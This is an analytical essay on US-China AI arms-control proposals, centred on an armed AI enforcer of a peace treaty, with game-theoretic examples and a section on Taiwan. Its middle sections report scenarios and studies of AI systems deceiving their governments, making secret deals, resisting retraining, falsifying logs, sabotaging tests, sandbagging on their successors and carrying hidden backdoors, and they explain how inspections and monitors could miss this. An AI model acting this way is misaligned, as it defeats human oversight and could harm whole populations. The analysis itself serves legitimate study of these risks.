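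Plan A argues that a plan can be worth writing even if it is unlikely to happen. Alexander calls it a floor against which people can judge what politicians propose during a crisis. That is a reason to publish the plan, but it does not answer Friedman's objection, because even if a crisis frightened both governments, they would still argue about who should be ahead.

### When a collapse is worse than no deal

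Friedman cites the project's own estimate that the agreement has about a 48 per cent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. That could leave both countries in more danger than if they had never signed. Davidson compares the chips that pile up under Plan A to dry tinder. If the deal broke down in 2040 and nobody destroyed the chips, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 might take less than a day. Many more companies and countries would have enough chips to start one, and they could immediately use every algorithm that the consortium had banned.

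How much this matters depends on how dangerous the race would have been without a deal. Suppose that a lasting agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe to 2 per cent, and that the whole 48 per cent are collapses. If the risk without a deal is 10 per cent and a collapse raises it to 20 per cent, signing leaves an average risk of about 10.6 per cent, slightly worse than not signing. If the risk without a deal is 50 per cent, signing lowers the average risk even if a collapse makes catastrophe certain. People who think the present race is likely to end in disaster can accept a fragile deal more easily than people who think it will probably turn out well.

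If the agreement collapsed, China would also be stronger than it is now, with American algorithms and, if the chips survived, far more computing power. That is bad for Washington, but it could be bad for Beijing too, because two evenly matched countries with huge stocks of chips would each have reason to fear that the other would move first. Forethought still concludes that Plan A would reduce the danger of losing control of AI by much more than it would increase the chance of Chinese domination.

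Davidson would start by limiting chips and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. If governments later found that they could monitor and destroy data centres reliably, they could add chips. Removing chips, by contrast, would mean persuading owners to scrap hardware worth enormous sums. But algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and the new methods may produce AI whose reasoning people can't read. Davidson leans towards this approach but isn't sure it is safer. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* takes the idea seriously, and says a version that mainly limited computing power would be easier to enforce.

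Friedman would have the two countries begin with much smaller commitments, such as warning each other of incidents, allowing limited visits to civilian data centres, and agreeing on tests for a few catastrophic abilities. The United States might relax some export controls in return. Each step would be reversible, and each country would pass laws meant to survive a change of leader. If the arrangement collapsed, both countries would be roughly where they are now, because neither would have moved its data centres abroad or published its research. But until the later steps took effect, either could keep racing towards superintelligence without breaking the agreement.

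## AI as the enforcer of a peace treaty

Under Plan A, a leader who caught the rival country cheating would have to order the destruction of its data centres, knowing that he would lose his own. He might hesitate until it was too late. A more radical proposal would leave enforcement to an AI system instead. The two governments would give it enough weapons to stop either of them from breaking their agreement, and neither could call it off alone.

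Supporters hope this would end the "Thucydides trap", the political scientist Graham Allison's term for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. They call the idea speculative. No government is known to be considering it, and today's AI models are far from reliable enough to enforce a treaty.

### The argument in five steps

1. Two rivals can nearly always find some deal that both would prefer to war, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over.
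2. They sometimes fight anyway, because nobody can hold them to the deal or check their secrets without passing them on.
3. An AI system with its own weapons could do both jobs. It could also follow the same rules indefinitely, which no human institution can promise.
4. The two countries' AI systems could work out the terms and the safeguards, even if people could not follow every detail.
5. Leaders would trust those systems enough to accept the result.

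The first two steps come from Fearon and Powell and have the best support. The main exception to the first is a government that values its rival's suffering in itself, and so counts some of war's destruction as a gain. Ukraine illustrates the second. In 1994 it agreed to give up the nuclear weapons it had inherited from the Soviet Union, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later. A company whose partner broke a contract could go to court and eventually have the partner's property seized, but Ukraine had no court that could enforce Russia's promise.

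The third step, enforcement, is new. The United Nations cannot enforce a treaty on Washington or Beijing, because each can veto action by the Security Council. In the gas-field example, an AI enforcer might control the pumps and a fleet of armed drones. If B, much stronger by next decade, shut the pipeline that carries A's half of the gas, the enforcer would detect that the flow had stopped, check that the pipe hadn't burst, and warn B. If B did nothing, the enforcer would reopen the valve and fight any soldiers B sent to close it again. Both states can foresee this, so B leaves the valve alone and A has no reason to attack now.

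This works only if the enforcer can beat B. B's strength will come from its new AI, so the enforcer needs either AI that is at least as good or the power to stop B from building it. In the first case, somebody has to keep updating the enforcer, and every update is a chance to tamper with it.

The argument also assumes that no country has already outgrown all its rivals, since such a country would have little reason to bind itself to a treaty. Supporters accept that one country could get that far ahead while others were still working out how to build an enforcer. They don't know how capable the enforcer would have to be, but think that a vast number of honest, human-level AI systems might be enough.

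### How rivals could build it together

Neither government would accept an enforcer the other had built alone. Under one proposal, the two countries' best AI systems would design and train a successor together, with each side checking the data and code the other contributes. The successor would then replace the systems that made it, at least in the armed forces.

Each side could also let the other's AI inspect the weights of its own model, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. An AI inspector could search billions of these numbers for signs of a hidden instruction, which no human team could do. But anyone who can read the weights can also copy the model, so the inspection would have to take place on a sealed computer like the one proposed for checking data centres.

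Under joint custody, the two sides would encrypt the finished enforcer and each keep half of the key, so that neither could copy or change it without the other. Similarly, two American missile officers must turn their keys together to launch. This partly settles who should be able to switch the enforcer off, since Washington and Beijing could do so only together. However, if a fault favoured China, Beijing could withhold its half of the key, leaving Washington stuck with a biased enforcer. The key also protects only the stored file. While the enforcer is running, its weights are in the memory of chips on somebody's territory.

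### Have states ever done this?

Supporters compare the enforcer to a federal government. The American states first tried a union without enforcement. From 1781, their Congress could ask them for money and soldiers but couldn't compel them to send any, and many states did not pay. Under the constitution that took effect in 1789, they accepted a government that could tax and raise an army. When 11 states later tried to leave, that government forced them back in a war that began in 1861 and killed more than 600,000 people.

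The European Union enforces its rules without weapons. In 2021 its court fined Poland €1 million a day in a dispute over how judges were disciplined. Poland refused to pay, so the EU deducted the money from funds it owed Poland. When Britain left the union in 2020, nobody tried to stop it by force.

These cases show that states can create an authority above themselves, but they are weaker evidence that the United States and China would do so. The American states had just fought a war on the same side, and their own voters would help elect the new government. The members of the European Union kept their armies. An AI enforcing a treaty between two nuclear powers would need more force than the European Union has, and the United States and China have less shared history to build on than the American states did.

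One advantage of an AI enforcer is that its job could be much smaller than a federal government's. It might only stop either country from attacking the other. Supporters expect the job to grow, though. They think that once two rivals trusted an enforcer with one rule, they would see the benefit of adding others, and might quickly move from a few limited agreements to a comprehensive one.

### How often could it fail?

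The gas-field example shows roughly how reliable the enforcer would have to be. A expects 1.4 from attacking now. Under a binding agreement, A would get all of the gas this decade and half of it next decade, for a total of 1.5, and B would get the remaining 0.5.

Suppose enforcement fails with probability *q*, in which case B keeps all of next decade's gas. The agreement is then worth 1 + 0.5(1 − *q*) to A. This is at least 1.4 if *q* is at most 0.2, so A would accept an enforcer that failed one time in five.

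An armed enforcer could also fail in a worse way, by attacking both states at the start and leaving them nothing from either decade. If the probability of this is *q*, the agreement is worth 1.5(1 − *q*) to A, and A will accept it only if *q* is at most about 7 per cent.

Both limits depend on how the two states divide the gas.

| Promised to A and B | Highest chance A accepts that B takes all of next decade's gas | Highest chance A accepts that both lose everything | Highest chance B accepts that both lose everything |
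|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 20% | 7% | 60% |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 33% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 1.75 and 0.25 | 47% | 20% | 20% |

Under the first split, B is willing to take much bigger risks than A because it expects only 0.2 from a war now, so it might press for an enforcer that A should refuse. Offering A more gas can raise the risk A will accept, but no split can persuade both states to accept more than a 20 per cent chance of disaster. Above that, the agreement would be worth less to them together than the 1.6 they would get from war.

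B also gains if enforcement fails in the milder way, so it has a reason to weaken the enforcer while helping to build it.

The table counts only gas. If the enforcer killed A's people, and A considered that ten times as bad as losing a decade's gas, A would accept only about a 0.9 per cent chance of it happening under the first split. If war were more destructive, A would accept a higher chance, but the enforcer would also be less necessary. Nuclear weapons already make war between the United States and China far more destructive than the war in the example, so the two countries would need an enforcer to prevent a deliberate war only if AI threatened to make their deterrents useless, or if one of them thought it could keep a war small.

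### Consensus-1

*AI 2027* (2025), the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, contains the most detailed picture of an AI enforcer. The enforcer, called Consensus-1, appears in both endings. *AI 2027* does not recommend either ending.

In the "race" ending, the leading American company keeps using AI that some of its researchers suspect of having its own aims. By 2029 both countries are covered in AI-designed weapons. As a way out, their AI systems propose replacing themselves with a single successor whose goal would be for America, China and everyone else to flourish. The two systems design the successor and its hardware together, and international monitors watch as each country replaces its old chips.

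But both of the original systems were deceiving their governments. They did not want to fight each other, so they made a real compromise between themselves, and Consensus-1 serves that compromise. It waits until its position is secure, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

The "slowdown" ending is more useful for judging the proposal, because the American system, Safer-4, serves its makers. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray its own government. The two AIs agree to divide the resources of outer space, with the larger share for Safer-4. They also write a decoy treaty for the public that gives both countries almost everything they want.

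Consensus-1 enforces both treaties. Its first duty is to uphold the secret deal, which takes precedence over any later order or attempt to retrain it. Safer-4 tells the White House everything, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy treaty. When protests break out in China around 2030, the government's own AI systems sabotage its efforts to suppress them, and the government falls.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) reuses Consensus-1 in a world with several leading AI companies.

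| Story | What Washington is told | What Beijing is told | What Consensus-1 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race ending | It will help both countries flourish | The same | Serves the AIs that designed it, then kills nearly everyone |
| Slowdown ending | The whole deal | A fair peace treaty | Upholds a secret deal in which China's AI betrays its government |
| 2026 scenario | The whole deal, though only top officials know | An arms-control treaty | Divides space among three AIs, with a quarter for the American side |

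In all three stories, Consensus-1 prevents a war between the United States and China, but at least one government is wrong about what the system is enforcing. International monitors do not catch this mistake, because they only confirm that each country has installed Consensus-1.

These are stories, so they can't show how often an enforcer would turn out this way. *AI-2027 Response* doubts that the American and Chinese AIs would cooperate so easily when one was so much more powerful. That objection is weak, since the weaker side can accept a smaller share. The paper argues more convincingly, about an earlier stage of the story, that an AI asked to build its own replacement might deliberately do poor work unless it was sure the new system would share its aims. The same problem could arise with a jointly built enforcer, since it would replace the systems that designed it.

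### What an inspection would miss

*AI 2027* argues that writing a treaty into an AI would be easy once researchers knew how to make a superintelligence follow any written set of principles, which it says is impossible today. The proposal therefore assumes a solution to one of the hardest problems in AI safety, and both governments would need to be able to confirm that it had worked.

Reading a model's weights doesn't currently show how it will behave. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe computer code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In follow-up work, a simple test of the model's internal activity could usually detect when it was about to misbehave. That is encouraging, but the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what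 to look for. The hidden trigger in an AI enforcing a treaty might be an event that had never happened before, such as the first day of a war over Taiwan.

The enforcer could also be sabotaged through its training data. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model with a preference for owls could pass it on to a second model trained on lists of numbers the first had generated, even though the lists had nothing to do with owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. Two governments could therefore reduce this risk by training the enforcer from scratch instead of starting from either side's model, but they could not be sure that there were no similar risks.

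Supporters reply that verification has to be good enough, not perfect. Superhuman AI might be able to check a model in ways people have not thought of, and large secrets are hard to keep. Courts and treaties already work even though nobody can read other people's minds. The arithmetic partly supports this reply. If B would forfeit all of next decade's gas when caught cheating, it should comply as long as the enforcer is more likely than not to catch it.

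That calculation is about catching B. It doesn't help if the enforcer itself cheats and the people checking it depend on other AI systems to interpret what they find. In *AI 2027*, American diplomats tell China that its AI, DeepCent-2, is probably deceiving it, and offer to prove this if they can see the weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, so the Americans supply tests that China can run itself. Chinese officials have older models run them, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it has been guarding the data centres where they took place. A lie detector would not settle the dispute either, because neither side would trust one that the other's AI had built.

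In the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, an honest American model and a dishonest one spend a week examining each other's memories and logs. The dishonest model has already altered its logs, and it points out everything suspicious in the other's record. Human experts find the results ambiguous. The president still shuts down the dishonest model because the evidence suggests it is more likely than not to be dangerous. That standard might be enough for switching off one company's product, but giving an AI control of an army requires much more confidence, as the 7 per cent limit in the gas-field example shows. The altered logs are plausible, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified theirs.

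### Why leaders might accept it anyway

It is hard to imagine Trump or Xi giving a machine control of weapons. Supporters expect leaders to become more willing gradually, as armed forces and economies become more automated and leaders come to rely on AI for important decisions. They expect the systems that negotiate the treaty to be ones that leaders already trust, and to be able to explain why the deal is better than the alternative. If the alternative is a war, or falling hopelessly behind within months, leaders don't need to trust the enforcer completely to accept the deal.

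Forbidding AI systems to negotiate would probably not stop a leader who wanted a deal. That leader could talk to the other leader directly or find another AI system to negotiate. The ban would work only if the country had already bound itself in a way that later leaders could not undo.

This plausibly explains why leaders might agree, but it doesn't show that they would be right to, since being desperate enough to accept a 40 per cent chance of disaster doesn't reduce that chance. In the 2026 scenario, world leaders accept Consensus-1 for much the same reasons. They think the treaty is narrower than it is, the AI systems are far better at deceiving them than they are at detecting deception, and they see few options besides war.

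The AI adviser also has a stake in the outcome. If it will shape the treaty's enforcer, its recommendation of the treaty is weaker evidence than it appears, however good its advice on other subjects has been. Governments could get a second opinion from a system with no part in the deal. The older models that tested DeepCent-2 were supposed to provide one, but they failed, partly because they had to work inside a security system that DeepCent-2 controlled. An independent check would need its own computers and guards, and preferably staff who had kept both separate from the start.

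### Before the enforcer starts work

Even a perfect enforcer cannot prevent a war that begins before it is installed. In *AI 2027*, replacing the chips takes several months. Both countries work at the same pace and replace the most important chips first, so that neither gains by pulling out.

The idea is that each country's own machines would act against it if it broke the treaty. Suppose each country has 100 units of computing power and has replaced 30 of them so far. A country that breaks the treaty then has 70 units on its side and 130 against it, made up of its own 30 replacement units and all 100 of its rival's. The replacement machines will also help to find any data centres it has hidden.

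The protection is weaker when the two sides are unequal. In the scenario, American companies had about seven times as much computing power as China in August 2027. If the United States had 700 units and China 100, and both had replaced 30 per cent, an American government that broke the treaty would have its 490 unreplaced units against the other 310. It would lose its majority only after replacing 43 per cent. Until then, China would depend on American goodwill, which the treaty was supposed to make unnecessary. This calculation assumes that every unit is equally useful in a fight, and a surprise attack could make China's position worse.

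In the 2026 scenario, making enough new chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, inspectors enforce the treaty by shutting down about 90 per cent of the world's computing power for AI and cutting the fast cables between the chips that are still running. Intelligence agencies hope that less than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power is hidden. The economy suffers badly. Tamper-resistant devices then let auditors confirm that servers are not training AI, so inspectors allow the fast cables again and data centres gradually come back online. Throughout this period, two of the AI systems that negotiated the deal are ready to attack if it collapses. The scenario's author says collapse would have been just as plausible, and that he wrote the version in which the treaty holds partly because it was easier to work out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found the sequence a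 little too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the exercises the project runs.

Suppose the enforcer in the gas-field example will work perfectly, but only starts running a year after the deal is signed. In each month before then, there is a 2 per cent chance that B pulls ahead and abandons the deal. The chance of this happening within the year is about 21 per cent, which is more than A can accept under the first split, so A would attack on the day of signing or refuse to sign.

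Handing over weapons has a similar weak point. If the United States and China each gave the enforcer their nuclear warheads in ten equal rounds, the first round would take about 370 American and 62 Chinese warheads. A secret American reserve of 50 would matter little then, because China would still have more than 550. After nine rounds China would have only 62 left, and the same reserve might look like preparation for a first strike.

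A threatened state might also turn to sabotage, and *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* warns that sabotage could escalate. A joint project to build the enforcer would be an obvious target, since sabotaging the project would be much easier than fighting the finished enforcer.

Supporters acknowledge that faster change makes promises harder to keep, but argue that it also raises the stakes, which gives everyone a stronger reason to negotiate. Critics argue that higher stakes instead make losing unacceptable to everyone, so somebody strikes first. They say supporters need to show that AI will improve cooperation faster than it increases the danger of one side taking everything.

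The critics' argument is stronger, at least in the gas-field example. If the value of the gas doubles and the costs of war stay the same, A expects 3 from attacking, exactly what its three-quarters share under the first split would now be worth. Before, A would have accepted an enforcer that failed one time in five, but now it can't accept any failure unless B offers it a larger share. Higher stakes help only if war also becomes more destructive. With nuclear weapons it probably would, unless one side expected to escape retaliation.

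### An enforcer with less power

Some proposals seek some of the benefit without arming an AI. *AGI Governance through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* would put most of the computing power for advanced AI under an international organisation, which could cut off anyone who misused it. Member states would keep their own means of intervening, from collective off-switches to action by a single state in extreme cases, partly to stop the organisation becoming a tyrant. Governments would then have a remedy if the enforcer went wrong, but they could also defy it. A powerful state that had decided to break the agreement might use its off-switch before the organisation could cut it off.

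*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing could slow AI down now, without futuristic technology, by giving auditors broad access to the major AI companies. Auditors cannot force a government to do anything, but a slower pace would make B less likely to pull ahead during the dangerous months when the two sides are still building the enforcer.

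The think tank LawAI proposes preventing the shift in power instead of punishing those who exploit it. Suppose a joint laboratory gave both countries the most powerful AI at the same time, and neither country built a better one elsewhere. In the gas-field example, A's chance of winning would not fall, so B would have no reason to break its promise next decade and A would need no enforcer.

In *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, Carayannis and Draper (2022) call for a treaty against war before superintelligence arrives. They fear that a state might use a superintelligence to dominate the world, or that the superintelligence might fight for domination itself. Arming an AI to stop states from seeking domination could create that second risk.

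The enforcer's powers matter as much as the rules themselves. An enforcer that could only switch off a country's AI chips would be less likely to destroy both sides if it failed, so governments could accept a higher chance of failure, closer to the example's 20 per cent than to its 7 per cent. That power might be enough to enforce a limit on training runs, but it would do much less to deter a country willing to lose its chips for the sake of Taiwan.

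## Taiwan, other countries and who gains from a settlement

Even if Washington and Beijing agreed on limits for AI, and an AI system enforced them perfectly, they could still fight over Taiwan with ordinary ships and missiles. A peace settlement would need terms for Taiwan and some understanding about the allies that the United States has promised to defend. It would also need limits on nuclear weapons, because AI may weaken each side's ability to retaliate.

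### Three positions on Taiwan

In a call in February 2026, Xi repeated to Trump China's old position that it "will never allow Taiwan to be separated from China", according to the Chinese account in The Irish Times' *China’s Xi warns Donald Trump over US arms sales to Taiwan* (2026). American governments have long said they "do not support" Taiwanese independence, but at the White House in September, Xi publicly asked Trump for the first time to "oppose" it, as Gan and Jiang (2026) report in *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call*. Jennifer Welch, a former White House official responsible for China and Taiwan, told them that Beijing would use the new wording to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support.

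Washington's position is less clear. In February 2025 the State Department deleted the words "we do not support Taiwan independence" from its website, but said its policy had not changed. Trump said in Beijing in May 2026 that he was against a declaration of independence (Rennolds, 2026, *Trump's independence warning prompts response from Taiwan*). He has also called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "negotiating chip". Congress approved the package in January, but ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026) reports that the White House is still holding it up.

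China's state news agency says Trump told Xi at their meeting in Shenzhen that the United States "does not support Taiwan independence". When reporters asked the White House to comment, it sent them only a joint declaration with China and Russia that does not mention Taiwan (NOWnews, *川習會台灣說法各表！*, 2026). Chiu Chui-cheng, the Taiwanese minister responsible for relations with China, said his government had checked and the Chinese report was "not fact" (United Daily News, *中方通稿見川普表態「不支持台獨」*, 2026). Trump may well have said it, since the words are standard American policy, but no American account confirms it.

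Taiwan's government calls the island "sovereign and independent" but promises to keep the status quo, under which it makes no formal declaration of independence (Al Jazeera's *In response to Trump, Taiwan says it is ‘sovereign and independent’*, 2026). It also says only the Taiwanese people can decide their future. Taiwan's parties disagree about how to deal with Beijing. Cheng Li-wen, who chairs the opposition Kuomintang, said in May that she would support Trump if he publicly opposed independence (Li's *Cheng Li-wen Hopes US Opposes Taiwan Independence*, 2026). The next election could therefore replace a Taiwanese government that accepted a deal with one that opposes it.

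### Can Taiwan be divided?

Taiwan cannot legally be both a province of China and a sovereign state, but rivals can divide the powers involved in governing an island, such as collecting taxes, commanding troops and joining international bodies. Beijing and Taipei already do this in a small way. Taiwan belongs to APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum, as "Chinese Taipei" and does not send its president to summits. It sent the founder of the computer maker Acer and a senior security official to Shenzhen, according to AsiaOne's *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026).

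The League of Nations settled a similar dispute between Finland and Sweden over the Åland Islands in 1921. Finland kept sovereignty, and the islanders got self-government, protection for the Swedish language and a ban on military bases. The arrangement still holds, although most islanders had wanted to join Sweden.

Suppose Taipei values self-government at 70 points and undisputed legal title to the island at 30. It now has self-government and a disputed title worth 15, for a total of 85. Suppose also that Beijing offers to take the title and leave Taiwan to govern itself. If Taipei sees a 30 per cent chance of a war in which it would lose everything, the status quo is worth 59.5 points to it and the deal is worth 70, so an acceptable split exists.

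Taiwan would find it harder to get foreign help once other countries accepted that it was Chinese. If Beijing could then take away Taiwan's self-government too, Taipei would need to be 85 per cent sure that it wouldn't. Few people in Taipei are likely to be that sure, because Beijing promised Hong Kong a high degree of autonomy for 50 years from 1997, then imposed a security law in 2020 that crushed most organised opposition there.

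Taipei might reject even a deal that Beijing was certain to keep. It would prefer the status quo if it put the chance of war below about 18 per cent. Better deterrence makes war less likely, so Beijing would have to offer more.

For Taipei, the risk that Beijing might not respect a division of Taiwan is a bigger problem than whether Taiwan can be divided. Indivisibility may be a bigger problem for Beijing than for Taipei. If Chinese leaders think they would lose power by giving up title to Taiwan, no trade concession will make up for it.

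### Terms, and what blocks them

| Possible term | Main obstacle | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent guarantee of the status quo | No acceptable split, because Beijing would have to give up unification | Little |
| No change for 30 years, then talks | No trust, because China may be much stronger by then | An enforcer could hold both sides to the wait |
| Fewer Chinese forces near Taiwan in return for fewer American arms sales | No trust, because ships can return quickly | An inspector could track the ships |
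| Chinese sovereignty with Taiwanese self-government | No consent in Taiwan, and no trust | An enforcer could protect self-government |
| A Taiwanese vote on the island's future | No acceptable split, because Beijing would reject independence as an option | Little |

Limits on forces look like the easiest of these to check. Suppose China moves 100 landing ships to ports 1,500 kilometres away, and the United States cancels the arms package, which includes missiles and air defences. If the ships started back, an AI system monitoring satellite images could report it within hours. But the ships would arrive in less than three days, while replacing the cancelled missiles could take years, so Taiwan would have an accurate warning but too few weapons to defend itself.

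Beijing may already be getting part of this trade without moving any ships. Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told reporters that Trump probably sees the delay in arms sales as temporary, while Xi increasingly treats it as a precedent. Singleton thinks sales will be harder to resume the longer the delay lasts.

A delayed decision lets Taipei keep its government and Beijing keep its claim for now. But it also brings back the gas-field problem, in which the stronger party later has no reason to honour its earlier promises. An enforcer could help if both sides accepted one, but it could not settle what happens in year 31, and each side would spend the 30-year delay preparing for that.

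Beijing suspended official contact with Taipei in 2016. An AI mediator could carry confidential drafts between them without either having to recognise the other. It could also test a draft against thousands of hypothetical incidents to find where the two sides would interpret it differently.

Writing Taiwan into an enforcer's rules would be much harder. Suppose the enforcer must stop any armed attack across an international border. If its designers treat the Taiwan Strait as a border, the enforcer makes Taiwan's separation permanent, and Beijing won't sign. If they treat Taiwan as part of China, an invasion is an internal matter that the enforcer won't stop.

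The designers could instead write a special rule that forbids both an attack on Taiwan and a declaration of independence. The enforcer would then have to decide whether a Chinese coastguard crew is attacking when it stops a freighter to inspect its papers, and whether a passport with "Taiwan" in larger letters, such as the one Taipei introduced in 2021, is a step towards independence. If it decided that the passport was a breach, it would be punishing an elected government for something its voters may have wanted.

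AI cannot consent to a settlement on behalf of Taiwanese voters. A model might predict that 60 per cent of them would accept a deal, or produce wording that more of them liked, but they would still have to vote on it.

### What the three leaders agreed

The meeting of Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 gives some idea of what great powers can agree on quickly. The evidence is better than for the Trump-Xi meeting earlier that day, because all three governments published similar accounts of the result. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) says the main difference between them was the order of the names.

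The declaration has four points, according to Global Times' *Full text* (2026). The three countries will seek reform of the United Nations, plan to produce more refined petroleum, and want the International Criminal Court to respect the immunity of state officials. They also reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* points out that they set no deadline or format for the dialogue. The declaration does not mention Taiwan, Ukraine or AI.

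Washington and Moscow jointly adopted the sentence on nuclear war in the 1980s. The five permanent members of the Security Council repeated it in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine and began hinting that it might use nuclear weapons. A crisis channel among the three powers would be more useful than the sentence. Xi proposed one, but the declaration does not include it. Kang reports that Trump said of disarmament, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard not to have them."

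The point about immunity is better evidence of who gains from such agreements. The three leaders agreed on protecting officials from prosecution, and nobody in the talks represented the people who might want to prosecute them. The International Criminal Court has issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over the war in Ukraine, and Washington imposed sanctions on the court in October.

Xi also urged the three powers to respect one another's territorial integrity, according to City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration*. Beijing would read a clause like that in a peace treaty as covering Taiwan, even though the wording would look harmless.

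### Countries outside the deal

The summit made smaller countries fear that the three leaders want to divide the world into spheres of influence (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit*, 2026). Those countries could hinder a deal that ignored them.

Taiwan could do so most easily. It had a secret nuclear-weapons programme until Washington forced it to stop in 1988, and losing American arms would give it more reason to try again. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A settlement that gave Beijing control of the factories could change the balance in AI, much as giving up the Golan Heights would change a military balance. The change might be smaller than it looks, because the factories need foreign machines and parts to keep running.

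Japan might not accept a Chinese takeover of Taiwan even if Washington did. Its prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said in 2025 that Japan could deploy its armed forces if a Chinese move on Taiwan also threatened Japanese territory, according to *Trump, Xi, Putin conclude historic meeting on Ukraine war, nuclear arm* (2026). Beijing would have to plan for a Japanese deployment even if Washington had signed a settlement. An ally that stopped believing American promises might also consider building nuclear weapons.

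Russia makes a two-country nuclear limit almost impossible. If the United States and China each accepted a limit of 1,000 warheads, the United States would have to cut about 2,700 from its military stockpile, while Russia would keep about 4,400. The United States would insist on including Russia, which has often demanded that British and French weapons count too. Russia and China also work together against American plans. Days after Trump's visit to Beijing in May, they issued a joint statement against Golden Dome, his missile-defence project, according to the South China Morning Post.

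Other countries' AI is a smaller problem for now. Trump suggested on 20 November that no country was close to the United States and China (Frudd, 2026). But a pause limited to those two would slowly remove their lead. A third country that started three years behind and kept advancing at the leaders' old pace would catch up three years into a five-year pause and finish two years ahead.

Washington and Beijing could try to keep chips from a country that had not signed the settlement, but they would need help from Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make the most advanced chips or the machines and materials used to make them. Each could ask for something in return, and Taiwan would presumably ask for security. The alternative is to use the settlement's enforcement system against countries that never signed, which would mean two governments ruling the others by force.

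### An agreement nobody can leave

Lock-in is an arrangement of power that the people living under it can no longer change. Most treaties favour whoever was strong when they were signed, but governments eventually abandon or rewrite them. An AI enforcer would not age or lose an election, and if it had the strongest weapons, nobody could remove it. Supporters of an AI-enforced settlement concede that it would serve whoever held power at the time, including people with bad aims. If the AI systems were loyal to leaders instead of countries, a few leaders could take everything from everyone else and keep it permanently.

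Rulers have made peace with each other before in ways that harmed their subjects. In 1820 Austria, Prussia and Russia agreed at Troppau to reverse revolutions in Europe, and the next year Austrian troops crushed one in Naples. The three governments stayed at peace with each other, but the arrangement did not last because they eventually fell out. Rulers who use soldiers against crowds also always risk having them change sides, as some Soviet troops did in Moscow in August 1991, but armed machines would not do so out of sympathy.

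A modern treaty could limit the freedom of Americans as well as Chinese. For example, it might forbid each country to support "subversion" in the other. If an American charity helped Chinese workers organise a strike online years later, Beijing could complain and the enforcer could shut down the charity's computers. Angry American voters might then elect a president who promised to change the rule, but she couldn't do it without Beijing's agreement.

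The objection is weaker against an enforcer that can only stop attacks across borders, because people could still replace their governments by election or revolt. But supporters expect an enforcer's role to grow once rivals trust it, so the limit on its powers would have to be hard to change.

### What the safeguards cost

The two governments could give the enforcer an expiry date, so that it shuts down after a fixed period unless both renew it. No generation would then bind all later ones. But a promise is worth less if everyone knows when it ends. In the gas-field example, A must expect at least 0.4 of next decade's gas to keep the peace now, and B has promised it half. If B takes everything once the enforcer shuts down, the enforcer has to run for at least eight years of that decade. A long term can therefore work, but a short one would bring back A's reason to attack.

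**Amendment rules.** A treaty could allow changes that both governments approve. If changes are easy, the stronger side can press the weaker one to accept new terms, so the original promise gives no protection. Making changes hard would lock both governments into the original terms. The American constitution has been amended 27 times, but it bars taking away a state's equal vote in the Senate without that state's consent. The small states won equal votes as a condition of joining in 1787. California now has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming, but each still has two senators.

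**Wider consent.** The deal could require approval from legislatures, voters and other countries. Governments might find a deal approved this way harder to abandon, which can make it more credible once it exists. But the requirement also makes a deal less likely. If ten parties each had an independent 90 per cent chance of approving, all ten would do so only about 35 per cent of the time. In a May statement, Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee welcomed the idea of AI talks but warned against "a Trojan Horse for technological surrender". Taiwanese voters would probably reject any terms that Beijing now accepts. That is a good reason to hold a vote, but it means that requiring wider consent might leave the most dangerous dispute unsettled.

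Some people would accept lock-in because the alternative could be nuclear war. That is a reason to accept the deal, but it does not make the deal any safer. It also weakens a government's negotiating position, because a government that says any peace is better than war has told its rival that it will not walk away from bad terms.

The argument also depends on how likely war is. Suppose a free peace is worth 100 points, a peace locked in by a deal is worth 60, and war is worth zero. Signing is then better only if the chance of war without a deal is above 40 per cent. Leaders and citizens may score the same deal differently. A leader who would stay in office under the deal might give it 95 points and sign if the chance of war was above 5 per cent. Citizens who gave it 40 would want to hold out unless the chance was above 60 per cent.
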